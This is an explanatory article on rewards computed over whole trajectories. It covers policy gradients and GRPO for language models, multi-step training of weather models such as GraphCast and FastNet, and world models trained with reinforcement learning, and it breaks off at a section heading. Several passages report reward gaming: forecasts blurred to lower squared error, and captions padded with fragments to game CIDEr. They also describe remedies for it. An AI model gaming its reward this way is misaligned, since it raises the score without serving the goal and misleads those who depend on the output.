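# Rewards computed from a whole trajectory: design, incentives and known failures

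## What a whole-trajectory reward is and how an agent learns from one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. In the textbook version, the system gets a reward after every move. In many tasks there is no sensible way to score a single move, so designers score the whole attempt. For example, they compare a ten-day weather forecast with the weather that followed, compare a planned path with the path a human driver took, or run a program's tests after a language model has made a long series of file searches and edits. A trajectory reward is a single number computed from a whole attempt. It is usually simple to define but hard to learn from, because learning has to change individual steps and one number doesn't identify which of them were good.

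### The basic terms

The agent is the system that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. It picks according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. After each action the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and may return a step reward.

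A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of an attempt to its end, and a rollout is a trajectory the agent produces by running its policy. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a rollout covers. The return is the sum of the step rewards. Some methods discount the return by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average return over all the rollouts its policy might produce.

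What counts as one step is partly a modelling choice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes two conventions. When a model answers a question in a single response, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the question plus the tokens so far. When a model works with tools over many turns, the action is its whole message for that turn, and the state includes the conversation and an environment that the model only partly observes. A single-response rollout runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while an agent's run typically takes 10 to 100 turns or more, each containing many tokens.

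### Sums, other functions of the path, and outcomes

The simplest trajectory reward is a sum or an average of step rewards. Such a reward is additive, meaning each step contributes a fixed amount regardless of what happens at the other steps. Most reinforcement-learning theory assumes this form.

A designer can also use some other function of the whole path, such as the largest error anywhere in a forecast, or a pass mark that requires every step to stay within a tolerance. A step's contribution then depends on the other steps. Under a maximum-error rule, an error of 2 on day five doesn't affect the score if day eight has an error of 3, but it determines the whole score if it is the largest error in the forecast.

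An outcome reward depends only on the end result. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents for long tasks, uses the most common version, in which a rollout earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A reward's timing doesn't determine what it depends on. For example, an agent may receive a maximum-error score after the last step, as it would an outcome reward, even though the score depends on every step.

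The choice among these functions determines which rollout gets the higher reward. Suppose one three-step forecast has errors of 0, 0 and 3, and another has errors of 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Errors (0, 0, 3) | Errors (1, 1, 1) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Mean squared error | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Final error | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Maximum error | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
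| All steps within 1 | no | yes | (1, 1, 1) |
| Share of steps exactly right | 2/3 | 0 | (0, 0, 3) |

Each of these measures suits some tasks. Squaring penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, which suits a vehicle that must never be three metres out of its lane. A count of exact steps suits a task where a near miss is worth nothing, such as copying a serial number. But the count treats an error of 3 and an error of 1 as equally bad, so training on it doesn't push a policy to keep its misses small. The tolerance rule similarly ignores differences between errors inside the band, and its result also depends on the band's width. Both forecasts fail at a tolerance of 0.5, and both pass at 3.

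### Turning a path function into step rewards

Non-additive rewards look incompatible with algorithms built for sums. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a designer can always convert one into the other. Let f be the function of interest. At each step the agent receives the amount by which that step changed f:

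rₜ = f(scores up to step t) − f(scores up to step t − 1)

The differences add up to f of the whole path. If the reward in the example above is minus the maximum error, the forecast with errors (0, 0, 3) gets step rewards of 0, 0 and −3. The forecast with errors (1, 1, 1) gets −1, 0 and 0, because a second error of 1 does not raise the maximum. The totals are −3 and −1, which match the rewards for the whole forecasts.

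For the conversion to work, the agent's state has to include the worst error so far, because the agent needs that number to compute the next step reward and to act well. In a two-step problem from the paper, the goal is to make the smaller of two rewards as large as possible, and the first reward is 1 or −1 by chance. If it was 1, the best second action is a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. If it was −1, winning the gamble can't raise the minimum and losing it would lower the minimum to −2, so the other action is better. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't tell which action is better. Remembering one number is enough for a maximum or minimum, and a mean needs two. A designer who finds no such shortcut can store every past score, but the state then grows with the rollout.

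In a simulated moon landing, Nägele and colleagues penalised one agent for its top speed during the flight and another for its squared speed summed over all steps. The agent with the top-speed penalty consistently found a better trade-off between a low top speed and the task's other rewards. In their investment experiment, the objective was the Sharpe ratio, the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. Agents trained on the exact ratio averaged 13.33 in the training years, against 10.51 for agents trained on the customary step-by-step approximation. In the later test years they scored 0.51 and 0.53 respectively, so the advantage of training on the exact ratio did not carry over to new data.

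The sum of rewards is sometimes the wrong objective. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) used the example of drug discovery, where a search through molecules succeeds if it finds one excellent molecule anywhere along the trajectory, regardless of the quality of the others. They derived a version of the standard learning equations for the expected maximum reward.

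*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a problem with converting a whole-trajectory reward into step rewards, for an agent that edits a mathematical summary of the shape of data. With discounting, the total depends on when the agent makes progress. Suppose the agent must reduce an error from 3 to 0 in three steps, and the reward for each step is the reduction it achieved. Without discounting, every successful rollout earns 3. With γ = 0.9, a rollout that removes one unit per step earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, one that removes everything at the first step earns 3, and one that waits until the last step earns 2.43, although all three end with zero error. The paper's simplest remedy is to give the whole reward at the end.

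### The policy gradient when the reward comes at the end

A reward that arrives only at the end still has to change the probabilities of earlier actions. The standard tool is the policy gradient, which is the direction to move the policy's parameters so that expected reward rises fastest. *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, derives it in a few lines, in this order.

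Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its reward and π for the policy. The objective J is the expected reward, a sum over all possible trajectories of their probability times their reward:

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It starts with the probability of the initial state and then, for each step, multiplies in the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state:

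P(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Calculus gives ∇P = P × ∇ log P, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)

which is again an average over trajectories, and an agent can estimate it by running the policy a number of times. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. What remains is

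∇J = average over rollouts of R(τ) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + …]

Each term in the brackets is the change in parameters that would make one action more likely in the state where the agent took it. R(τ) is outside the brackets, so it multiplies every term. The derivation doesn't depend on how R is computed. R can be a sum, a maximum or the result of a test suite, and it doesn't have to be a smooth function of the agent's output.

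When step rewards are available, the agent can reduce noise by counting, for each action, only the rewards that follow it, called the reward-to-go. The formula stays correct on average because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. With a single reward at the end, this improvement disappears. That reward comes after every action, so without discounting, the reward-to-go equals R(τ) at every step. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that with one terminal reward, it makes no difference whether a language model's response is treated mathematically as a single action or as a thousand.

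He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that rewarding a whole response only at its last token introduces no systematic error. They share the intuition that this may seem crude, since a reader can often judge a response well before the end. The proof assumes that each token has some true but unknown reward and that the response's score is the sum of these, discounted or not. The score alone then yields the correct gradient on average, but an estimate can be right on average and still need an impractical number of rollouts.

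### Baselines, and why shared credit works at all

When all rewards are negative, as they are when the reward is minus an error, multiplying by the raw reward pushes down the probability of every action the agent tried, though less for good actions than for bad ones. Subtracting a baseline fixes this. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or step did than expected. Positive advantages make actions more likely and negative ones make them less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the gradient but leaves its expected value unchanged, because the action probabilities in any state sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ log π over the actions is zero.

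Even when every step in a rollout receives the same credit, combining several rollouts can still assign credit to the right step. In a small example, an agent chooses left or right, then red or blue. Left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0, and the colour has no effect. Four rollouts cover the four combinations, so the mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting this mean from each rollout's reward gives +0.5 to both steps of the two left rollouts and −0.5 to both steps of the two right rollouts. The total is +1 for left and −1 for right. Red and blue each receive +0.5 from one rollout and −0.5 from another, so their totals are zero. Each rollout gives the colour credit or blame it didn't earn, but these errors cancel across the four rollouts.

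If the sample contains only left-red and right-blue, red gets exactly as much credit as left, and the agent cannot tell their effects apart. Long rollouts nearly always have this problem, because no sample of practical size covers the combinations of a hundred choices. Zhang's example is an agent that makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of correct actions. If the run fails, all of those actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

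Jang bounds how fast the noise in the gradient estimate grows with response length. The estimate for a response of T tokens is a sum of T terms, so its variance contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances between pairs. In the worst case, when every pair of terms is positively correlated, the variance grows with the square of the length. Jang wrote the note to correct his earlier claim that treating tokens as separate actions caused this growth; the cause is the length of the sequence. Treating tokens separately lowers the variance when trustworthy step rewards exist, but language-model developers mostly lack such rewards, so they score the whole response.

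### GRPO: a group of rollouts as its own baseline

An advantage needs a baseline, and the older approach trains a second neural network to supply it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, learns such a network to predict the expected reward from each point in a response. The network is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with one another. For rollout i with reward Rᵢ, the advantage is

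Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token of the rollout gets this same value.

Take four forecasts of the same event with errors of 1, 1, 2 and 4, and let the reward be minus the error. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, construct rewards this way for measures where lower is better. The rewards are −1, −1, −2 and −4, and their mean is −2. The differences from the mean are 1, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares sum to 6; a quarter of that is 1.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.22. The advantages are therefore 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. (Dividing the squares by three instead of four, as some software does, gives smaller values with the same signs and order.)

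Each advantage applies to every step of its rollout. The forecast with error 4 may have been perfect for its first few steps, but the update still makes those steps less likely. The forecast with error 2 is neither reinforced nor discouraged at any step, however accurate or inaccurate that step was.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, the absolute scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. If the errors above had been 100 times smaller, the advantages would have been the same. Nearly equal rewards can therefore produce a full-sized update. Rewards of −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 and −1.01 give the last rollout an advantage of −1.73, which is larger in magnitude than the one for the error of 4 above. With pass-or-fail rewards, the same division favours rare successes. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

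The complete GRPO objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits the gain from changing that ratio so that a single batch cannot move the policy too far. It also averages over the tokens of each output, a length normalisation that has consequences in long runs, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1, so the gradient is the one derived above with Âᵢ in place of R(τ), apart from the length averaging and the penalty.

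*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, which is far shorter than what agents produce now. GRPO training raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The paper also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step and gives every token its reward-to-go, the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward.

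The policy learns nothing about the task from a group whose rewards are all equal. Every difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using model on mathematics, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In both cases, a pass-or-fail reward produces learning only on tasks that the current policy solves some of the time. Tasks far beyond its ability contribute nothing, even if some failed attempts came much closer than others.

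Any reward of this kind has three problems. Credit assignment is hard because one number for the whole rollout does not show which steps caused it. The agent can learn to game the reward because training favours whatever raises it, including behaviour that does nothing for the intended goal. Rollout length matters because adding steps can change both the noise in the learning signal and the behaviour that scores best.

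## Weather models trained on forecast error over several steps

A machine-learning weather model predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeats this step to make longer forecasts. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) described a Google DeepMind model of the same name that takes the two most recent states of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state holds 227 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights, for each of about a million points on the globe.

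Errors compound in a multi-step forecast because each step starts from an imperfect prediction. A model trained only on real weather also has no training on the slightly wrong states it produces. The usual remedy is to train on rollouts. Developers start the model from a real past state, run it for K steps, and compare every prediction with the weather that followed. They mostly use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for the comparison.

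### The multi-step loss

Nguyen, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting*, write the training objective as an average over the steps of the rollout:

L = (1/K) × Σ Eₖ, summed over k = 1, …, K

Eₖ = average over places and variables of w × (predicted value − recorded value)²

The weight w sets how much each variable and location counts. Training minimizes the loss L, so −L is an additive trajectory reward. Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on single steps first, then with K = 4 and finally with K = 8. GraphCast's developers made 300,000 updates on single steps, then 11,000 while raising K from 2 to 12. Twelve steps cover three days, so the training loss never included the last seven days of a ten-day forecast.

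GraphCast weights forecast errors by air pressure, which favours the lower atmosphere. The highest levels, where pressure is 50 hPa or less, got only 0.66% of the total weight. GraphCast mostly beat HRES, the European Centre's leading physics-based forecast, but it did worse in the stratosphere. Lam and colleagues suspect that the low weights contributed, but they have not established the cause.

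### How credit reaches earlier steps

A weather model's forecast loss is a smooth function of its predictions, which are a smooth function of its parameters. Training can therefore calculate exactly how a small change in each parameter would change the loss of a given rollout. This isn't possible with a language model's test results, which jump from fail to pass, so training has to estimate the effect of each action from many sampled attempts.

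A toy model with a single parameter a shows how this works. The model predicts each value by multiplying the previous one by a, so from x it forecasts ax and then a²x. Suppose the second forecast misses its target by e. The gradient of e² with respect to a is

2e × (ax + ax)

The first ax is the parameter's effect in the second step, where the input was ax. The second ax is its effect in the first step. Raising a slightly changes the first forecast in proportion to x, and the second step multiplies that change by a. An error at step 2 therefore changes what the model does at step 1, by an amount that depends on how strongly step 1 affected that error. Backpropagation through time is the same calculation for a large network over many steps.

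Each training batch still uses random start dates, but training does not sample actions or need to compare rollouts. Weather models are therefore useful for studying what a metric favours, because noise in credit assignment hides much less of the metric's effect.

Training on more steps mainly requires more memory, because calculating the gradient uses the intermediate results of all K steps. GraphCast's developers fitted twelve steps into each processor's 32 gigabytes partly by discarding some results and computing them again later. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) instead divided the map of the globe among several processors.

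### Why squared error favours the average outcome

The weather several days ahead is uncertain, given what the model has to go on. Let Y be the value that eventually occurs, m its mean over all the outcomes consistent with the model's input, and c the forecast. Writing Y − c as (Y − m) + (m − c) and squaring gives

average of (Y − c)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − c)²

The cross term disappears because Y − m averages to zero. The first term on the right is the spread of the possible outcomes, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when c = m, so the conditional mean m is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error.

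Suppose a storm will end up at position −10 or +10 with equal chance. A forecast of 0 always misses by 10 and costs 100. A forecast of +10 costs nothing half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average. Any other forecast c costs 100 + c². The best-scoring forecast is a place where the storm never is. (Unsquared distance favours the median instead, and here it rates every forecast from −10 to +10 equally.)

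A weather model outputs a value at every point of a map rather than the storm's position, so the average looks different. Suppose the storm is equally likely to bring a wind of 40 to town A or town B, and leaves the other town calm. The table adds up the squared errors for the two towns.

| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at A, 0 at B | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
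| 0 at both | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 at both | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The best-scoring map has a half-strength wind in both towns, which cannot happen. A forecast of a full-strength storm does no better on average than a forecast of no storm. If it puts the storm in the wrong town, the error counts twice, once for predicting a storm there and once for missing the storm in the other town. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. With many possible positions instead of two, the average becomes a broad, weak smear, which forecasters call blurring.

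Wind directions average in the same way. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 metres per second, either 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right of a line. The average of the two wind vectors points along the line, but its speed is only 8.7 metres per second. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, describe how models tend to compensate for uncertain direction by predicting lower speeds. They scored speed and direction separately in their own model's loss, which improved its wind speeds.

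Possible weather outcomes diverge over time, so their average still looks like real weather at six hours but is much smoother at three days. A longer training rollout therefore includes more steps at which smoothing reduces the error. These late steps also have the largest errors, so they account for most of the average error when all steps are weighted equally. Because the same network produces every step, parameters that suit the twelfth step can make the first one worse.

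*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs. Every model trained on squared error blurred its forecasts, weakening fine detail more where it was less predictable. Forecasts of extreme events were too mild, and the more extreme the event, the larger the error.

Whether this counts as reward gaming depends on what the forecast is for. The average is the right forecast for minimizing expected squared error at each point. But someone preparing for a hurricane needs to know how strong the wind could be, and the model has improved its score by leaving that information out.

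### How far ahead to train

Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. The versions trained on longer rollouts tended to be more accurate at long range and less accurate at short range. They had also had slightly more training, though the developers doubted this made much difference. Blurring by itself lowers squared error, so it could explain the whole gain at long range.

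To test this, Lam and colleagues blurred the forecasts with filters fitted separately for each variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for). Each filter weakened detail at each spatial scale by the amount that minimized squared error. They fitted the filters on 2017 data and tested them on 2018 data. Versions trained with longer rollouts improved less when filtered, and the improvements generally began only at lead times beyond those covered in training. Within the training range, the models had already learned to blur by about the right amount. But even when every version was filtered, those trained with longer rollouts still had lower errors at long lead times, so blurring did not explain all of their advantage.

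This extra skill may not come entirely from better predictions of how weather moves. A trained network can preserve predictable detail along coasts and mountain ranges while smoothing uncertain detail elsewhere, whereas each filter blurs the whole globe equally. Some of the network's remaining advantage may therefore come from blurring in the right places. Uniform blurring explains little of how often GraphCast beat HRES. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time before filtering, and on 88.0% after both had received their best filters, although the margins generally shrank.

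FastNet, a similar model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, reached a limit sooner. In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) extended the training rollout from two steps to twelve for a version with a grid spacing of about one degree. Longer rollouts lowered the long-range error in temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, until they reached about seven steps, or nearly two days. Beyond that, the forecasts kept getting blurrier while the error levelled off or rose. The six-hour forecast got slightly worse over most of the process, and the one-day forecast also began to worsen after about six steps.

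The conditional-mean argument doesn't explain blurring past this point, because a forecast smoother than the conditional mean also has a higher squared error. The extra blurring must have another cause, perhaps that the single network had to compromise between early and late steps, or that training failed. Daub and colleagues suspect a training failure in the runs with ten to twelve steps, so the evidence for a natural limit comes mainly from the runs with eight and nine steps.

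The limit also varies between models. A finer-grained FastNet was still improving at seven steps, where its training stopped. Daub and colleagues cite an earlier one-degree model that improved up to twelve steps, though most of the benefit came within the first four. They also cite a model with one-day steps that gained from four-day rollouts. The FastNet version they selected had its largest advantage over the Met Office's physics-based model at about 48 hours, close to the end of its training rollout.

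### Scoring strength and position separately

One remedy changes the loss so that weakening a feature no longer pays. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, developed the adjusted squared error. It splits a weather map into waves of different lengths, much as one can split a sound into frequencies. At each wavelength, let A be the strength of the forecast's waves and B the strength of the real ones. Let r be the coherence, which is 1 if the two patterns line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The ordinary squared error at that wavelength is

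(A − B)² + 2AB(1 − r)

The first term penalizes errors in wave strength, and the second penalizes errors in position. But the second term contains A, so forecasting weaker waves when their position is uncertain can reduce that penalty. For a given r, the total is lowest at A = rB. If B is 10 and r is 0.5, the total is 100 for full-strength waves and 75 for half-strength waves.

The adjusted version replaces AB in the second term with the larger of A² and B²:

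(A − B)² + 2 max(A², B²)(1 − r)

As long as A is below B, the position penalty no longer depends on A, so weakening the waves only increases the strength penalty. In the same example, the total penalty is still 100 at full strength but is now 125 at half strength. The total is lowest when A = B, however uncertain the position is.

Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further on this loss. Its effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which a forecast keeps realistic detail, improved from 1,250 kilometres to 160 kilometres. Its predictions of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved.

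Dunstan and colleagues applied the method to FastNet and found that the usual error rose by a few percent. For Hurricane Ian in 2022, the version trained on ordinary squared error greatly underestimated the peak winds. The adjusted version recovered the storm's structure at longer lead times, though both versions underestimated the fall in pressure at its centre. Across the year's strongest wind events, the adjusted version showed some tendency to overestimate wind speeds.

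Dunstan and colleagues also measured realism directly, by comparing the strength of detail at every scale in FastNet's forecasts with ERA5. FastNet produces false detail at about the spacing of its internal mesh. This false detail grew with lead time and partly made up for the real detail the model was losing, so for some variables the score improved as the forecasts got longer. Leaving out the smallest scales restored the expected decline.

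To remove the false detail, they added the differences between neighbouring points to the loss. That change also raised the error on its own, but a model trained with both changes had nearly the same squared error as the original and much more realistic detail. This was possible because the original model's forecasts did not exactly match the conditional mean, which minimises expected squared error. Sharpening a forecast that did match it would raise the expected squared error, but real models differ from that mean in many ways, and some of those errors can shrink while others grow.

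Subramanian and colleagues leave the choice until the end of training. They train one model on single steps, then finish it either with long rollouts, to lower error at long range, or with the adjusted loss, to produce sharper maps. The final stage can be as short as 5% of training, so a forecasting centre could make both versions without repeating the single-step training.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

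Another remedy is to let the model give more than one answer. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same moment, and its spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Developers can train a model to produce one with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives it for N members x₁, …, x_N and an outcome x as

CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x| − (1/2N²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

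The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance to itself. Lower scores are better, so only the second term rewards spread among the members. Spread helps only up to a point, because members far from the outcome raise the first term.

In the storm example, suppose the forecast has one member at −10 and one at +10. Whichever way the storm goes, one member is right and the other misses by 20, so the first term is 10. The four distances between members are 0, 20, 20 and 0, which average 10. Subtracting half of that average gives a score of 10 − 5 = 5. A single forecast has no spread to subtract, so a forecast of 0 scores 10, and a forecast of +10 also scores 10 on average. The best-scoring forecast now has both members at positions the storm can actually take.

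Developers feed the model random numbers along with the weather so that the same starting state produces different ensemble members. *CSU-PCAST* (2025), a model for rain and other weather, trains with two members, each running forward on its own earlier predictions. The gradient travels back through every member as before, but each update requires a separate rollout for each member. *Swift* (2025) uses CRPS to adjust ensemble spread because its basic training objective does not account for forecast uncertainty.

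The ordinary formula penalises a small ensemble for its size. Suppose a model has learned the storm's true odds and draws two members independently. Half the time they land in different places and score 5. The other half, they land in the same place and score 0 or 20, depending on the outcome. The average score is 7.5, whereas a very large ensemble with the same odds would score 5.

The "fair" version replaces 2N² with 2N(N − 1). Two members in different places now score 0, two in the same place still average 10, and the overall average is 5, the same as for the large ensemble. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) evaluates its models with the fair version for this reason, and *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) trains on it. The correction depends on members being drawn independently, because two members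 that always landed on opposite sides would always score a perfect 0. The fair score for two members is 0 whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are, so a single score is little evidence of whether the spread is right. *CSU-PCAST* uses an "almost fair" version, which lies between the two formulas.

*Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) uses CRPS over whole trajectories to train random terms that represent the fast, small-scale part of Lorenz '96, a small set of equations that researchers use as a stand-in for the atmosphere. The resulting ensembles were accurate and sharp, and in short forecasts they beat ensembles whose random terms had been fitted to the system's momentary rates of change. The part of the score that subtracts the members' spread also made training more stable. The result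 supports training on trajectories, but Lorenz '96 is too small to show how much a global model would gain.

When developers calculate CRPS separately at each place and add up the results, the total does not measure whether the forecasts for different places are consistent with each other. In the two-town example, one ensemble has a member with the storm at A and a member with the storm at B. Another has a member with storms at both towns and a member with no storm. Each town gets one forecast of 40 and one of 0 in both ensembles, so the scores are identical, although only the first ensemble describes weather that can happen.

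## World models rewarded for multi-step prediction accuracy

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. Given a camera image and a planned movement of a robot arm, for example, it predicts the next image. An agent can use a world model to compare plans before acting, and developers can use one to test an agent without a real robot. Like a weather model, a world model takes its own predictions as inputs, so errors compound. But it also has to predict the results of different actions. Many world models also produce discrete tokens, and choosing a token is not differentiable, which blocks the exact gradients used to train weather models.

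### Why likelihood training can miss the metric

Developers usually train these models by maximum likelihood. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the recorded next state, given the recorded tokens before it. In *RLVR-World*, Wu and colleagues argue that this objective is only a stand-in for what users want, such as accuracy or a realistic picture.

The loss on an image token depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a slightly darker patch of table or a bright red patch. As with weather models trained on single steps, the loss also doesn't measure how the model continues from its own mistakes. A trajectory reward accounts for both, because the model generates a whole rollout, a decoder turns the tokens into images or text, and a metric compares the result with the recording.

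Researchers first used this approach on text generators. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced MIXER, which starts with likelihood training and gradually applies reinforcement learning on a sentence-level score to more of each sentence, working backwards from the end. One such score was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) compared each sampled caption's score with a baseline, the score of the caption the model would normally output.

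The training reward, CIDEr, counts word sequences that a caption shares with human captions. When the count omitted the end-of-sentence marker, training favoured captions with fragments such as "with a" and "and a". These fragments occur in many human captions, so they earned matches without adding information. Counting the marker as a word fixed the problem, because a caption that broke off mid-phrase no longer matched how human captions end.

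### Seven video frames as one rollout

Wu and colleagues applied the method to video of a robot handling objects on a table. Their model receives the current image, an earlier image for context and the robot's actions, and predicts the next seven images. Each predicted image takes 80 tokens, so a rollout has 560. The reward is

R = −Σ [L₁(predicted image, recorded image) + LPIPS(predicted image, recorded image)], summed over the seven images

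L₁ measures the absolute difference between pixels. LPIPS, a perceptual error, compares features that a separate neural network extracts from the two images. The reward is additive over images, but GRPO gives all 560 tokens of a rollout the same advantage.

Before this training, the model often repeated images instead of showing the robot move. Wu and colleagues suspect that likelihood training encouraged this, because about 20% of the tokens in each image are the same as in the previous one. To find out how much of the improvement came from removing repetition, they also sampled from the original model until it gave an output without repetition. The table multiplies both errors by 100.

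| Model | Repetition rate | Mean squared error | Perceptual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 48.6% | 0.659 | 14.8 |
| Same model, resampled until no repetition | 0% | 0.593 | 14.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 0.486 | 13.4 |

Resampling accounted for 0.4 points of the 1.4-point fall in perceptual error, so most of the improvement came from better images rather than fewer repeated ones. Further likelihood training helped little. Perceptual error was still 14.5 after another 150,000 steps, whereas reinforcement learning took only a few hundred.

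The choice of metric mattered too. In a simpler task, predicting a single image, Wu and colleagues trained five versions of the model, each on a different image metric. Each version generally scored best on the metric it had trained on. A designer who picks squared error, for example, also rewards blurred averages.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses a similar group comparison to train a robot video model on its own rollouts. The model generates images by gradually removing noise, a method called diffusion.

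A model with lower image error can still predict the wrong outcome. Wu and colleagues used their models to estimate how often several robot policies would succeed at opening and closing drawers, with a person judging the final image of each simulated attempt. The best policy opened real drawers 81.5% of the time, but the estimate was 48.9% with the original world model and 62.2% with the reinforced one. In tasks that involved picking up objects, the models often showed a successful grasp even when the arm was some distance from the object. The training data came from expert demonstrations with no failed grasps, which probably explains the error. A reward that compares predictions with the same kind of recordings can't correct this error.

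### Why maximizing expected reward narrows the outputs

Suppose that a robot's push will tip a cup over with probability 0.6 and leave it standing with probability 0.4. Likelihood training favours a model that predicts each outcome with its true probability. Now let the reward be 1 for the correct outcome and 0 otherwise. A model that says "tips over" with probability p has an expected reward of

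0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Suppose a fall has probability 0.6, a model predicts one with probability p, and each correct prediction earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. A model with the true probabilities earns 0.52 on average, while one that always predicts a fall earns 0.6. Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for the possible outputs, so a model maximizes it by putting all its probability on the output with the highest expected reward. An ensemble score such as CRPS avoids this incentive by scoring several predictions together.

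GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model works against the narrowing. If the objective is the expected reward minus β times the drift (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(R/β)

Wu and colleagues used β = 0.001. At that value, if two outputs differ in reward by 0.005, the higher-reward one becomes about 148 times more likely relative to the other. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these numbers, but a penalty this small still allows a large shift in output probabilities.

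One result from Wu and colleagues fits this account. On the one-image task, a single prediction from the reinforced model was better than the best of five from the original model. But when they compared the best of 100 predictions from each, the original model did better.

Narrowing would produce this pattern. For example, an original model might predict the right outcome 5% of the time in every case, while a tuned model always gets 60% of cases right and never gets the others. With one sample per case, they score 5% and 60%. With 100 samples, the original model finds the right outcome at least once in 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of cases, while the tuned model stays at 60%. Picking the best of 100 predictions requires knowing what happened, so the tuned model is more useful to someone who needs one prediction, but a planner checking for rare accidents may be better off with the original.

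### Rewarding the intermediate states of a text world

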